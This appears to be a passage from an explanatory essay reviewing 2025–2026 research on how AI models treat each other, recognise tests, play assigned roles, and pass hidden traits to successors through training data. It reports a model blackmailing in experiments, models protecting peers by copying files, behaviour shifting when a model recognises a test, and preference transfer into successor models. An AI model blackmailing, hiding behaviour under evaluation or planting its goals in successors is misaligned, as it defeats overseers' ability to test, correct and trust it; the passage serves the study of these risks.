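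Models may treat other models differently depending on their family. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied how five models treated other AI agents in seven work settings, measuring behaviour such as comforting, helping or sharing resources with them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than others, while Grok 4.3 treated other Groks worse. The average difference was up to 13 percentage points. Cassel and colleagues work with Anthropic, whose model showed the most concern for other agents overall, so an independent replication would be useful.

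### Recognising a test and playing a role

A model that recognises a test might hide behaviour it would show in real use, or exaggerate it because the test scenario seems to call for it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, but most other results changed little. Recognition may therefore make some test results slightly too reassuring. The suppression reduced what the model wrote about being tested more than it reduced unwritten recognition, so the true effect of recognition could be larger.

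In the Qwen blackmail experiment, researchers took the opposite approach and told the further-trained model that its situation was real. The model blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs without this statement, and in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 with it, depending on where in the prompt it appeared. These differences are too inconsistent to show a clear effect. Even without the statement, the model had rarely mentioned the possibility of a test, so there was little suspicion to remove.

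Role-play is a harder problem when inferring a model's terminal goals. In the experiments by Migliarini and colleagues, the same model defends either the old system or the new one, depending on which the prompt says it is. This is evidence of a bias towards an assigned role, and it gives little reason to think the model has a goal of preserving its own weights.

Other experiments show that such roles change easily. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents share a dwindling resource and can vote to remove themselves or one another. When scarcity was fatal, a short note about duty to the community led each of eight models to approve its own removal in 70 to 100 per cent of votes. When the note was about self-interest instead, six models never approved their own removal, and the other two did so in 10 per cent of votes.

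Loyalty to a group can change just as easily. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, assigned agents to arbitrarily labelled groups and had them play ten rounds of a points-sharing game. Agents came to favour their own group after seeing its members favour each other. This favouritism nearly vanished when Chen scripted a history of equal treatment, and it reversed in all 15 models given scripted histories when agents saw their own group favour the other one.

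Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz research, doesn't know why the models protect each other and lists role-play among the possible explanations. She argues that the need for monitoring is the same whatever the cause. Her argument works well for a single harmful act, since a model that copies files as part of a role has still copied them, but it is less convincing for the competition between A and B. To hold a lead for years, A would have to pursue the same goal through many tasks, instructions and rounds of retraining. A tendency that one sentence can reverse would probably not last that long, unless the system learned to write and preserve its own instructions.

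### Traits hidden in ordinary data

If A writes training data for its successor, its preferences might pass to the successor even when the data are about something else.

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) illustrates it with a "teacher" model instructed to love owls. The teacher continues short lists of numbers, and a "student" model then trains on the lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls, but it often names owls when asked about animals.

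Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several open-weight models. They removed any answer that contained more than numbers and separators, and trained each student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When the teacher loved wolves, the share of a Qwen student's answers mentioning wolves rose from about 9 per cent to as much as 50 per cent with Qwen's usual system prompt, and to 98 per cent with one that identified the model as ChatGPT. But the student had to receive the same system prompt in the test as in training, and with no system prompt in the test the share was only about 13 per cent.

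### Why a shared starting point seemed necessary

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the student and teacher starting with the same parameters. If learning to love owls shifts the teacher's parameters by a small amount *d*, its output on a list of numbers changes by about *Jd*, where *J* measures how each parameter affects that output. When a student with the same starting parameters takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, its parameters shift in proportion to *J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*.

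The component of this step along *d* is proportional to |*Jd*|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's parameters, or at least not away from them, whatever the training data are about. If the student started from different parameters, its *J* would be different and this guarantee would not hold. Cloud and colleagues also did not find the effect in early tests between models with different starting points.

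Later experiments found that a shared start helps but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small Pythia models that differed in their starting parameters, the order of their original training data, or both. They measured each student against control students trained on lists from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control, and by how much these students typically exceeded their matched control.

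| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 points |
| Same start, different data order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Traits can therefore transfer between different models, but the effect is usually weak when the student model trains only on lists of numbers. The strongest cases often needed so much training that the student models became worse at ordinary language.

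A second training method gave stronger results. The student writes text, the teacher supplies its probability for each possible next word, and the student adjusts its probabilities to match. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, a teacher made from a different model passed on more of the preference than one made from the student's own base model.

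The smallest Pythia model tested, with 160 million parameters, passed the preference to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little from them. Transfer from smaller to larger models is the direction that matters for A if its successor is larger.

Ordinary text can also carry preferences from one model family to another. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes work by Draganov and colleagues in which a simple set of concise answers passed on biases that none of the defences they tried could reliably detect.

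Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, and vanished when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia even when they trained every parameter. The two groups used different models and training settings, so both results may be correct.

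If A's goal could spread this way, later systems would be more likely to share it, and people would have to offer A more for its cooperation. One proposal for making deals with AI suggests giving each generation different random starting weights. This would probably block most transfer through lists of numbers, but it might do little against transfer through word probabilities or ordinary text.

Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, which are much simpler than a lasting goal that guides plans. They also measured these preferences straight after the student's training. A real successor would go through much more training, which could weaken or replace the traits it had picked up. The teachers weren't trying to influence the student, either. A system that tried might do better, but it would first have to work out which data would have the intended effect.

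### Competing for the same computers

One setting in the study by Cassel and colleagues is closer to the contest between A and B. An agent has just enough time on a shared computer cluster to finish its work before a deadline. A second agent then arrives and can't run anything unless the first gives up some of its places in the queue.

Grok 4.3 was the most willing of the five models to give up places, followed by GPT-5.5, though only 17 percentage points separated the most and least willing. When the first agent refused, the second occasionally tried to trick it into giving way, but the first generally recognised the deception. In other settings too, Claude helped more when it had to give up less to do so, which suggests that systems might cooperate less when they have more to lose.

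The queue lasts for one task, and the winner gains nothing it can use to become stronger. None of these experiments follows two deployed systems with different lasting goals as they compete for resources over months. Such a test would have to introduce one system later than the other and let each use what it won to become more capable. Researchers could then see whether the first system's share grew, and whether it tried to stop the second while it still could.
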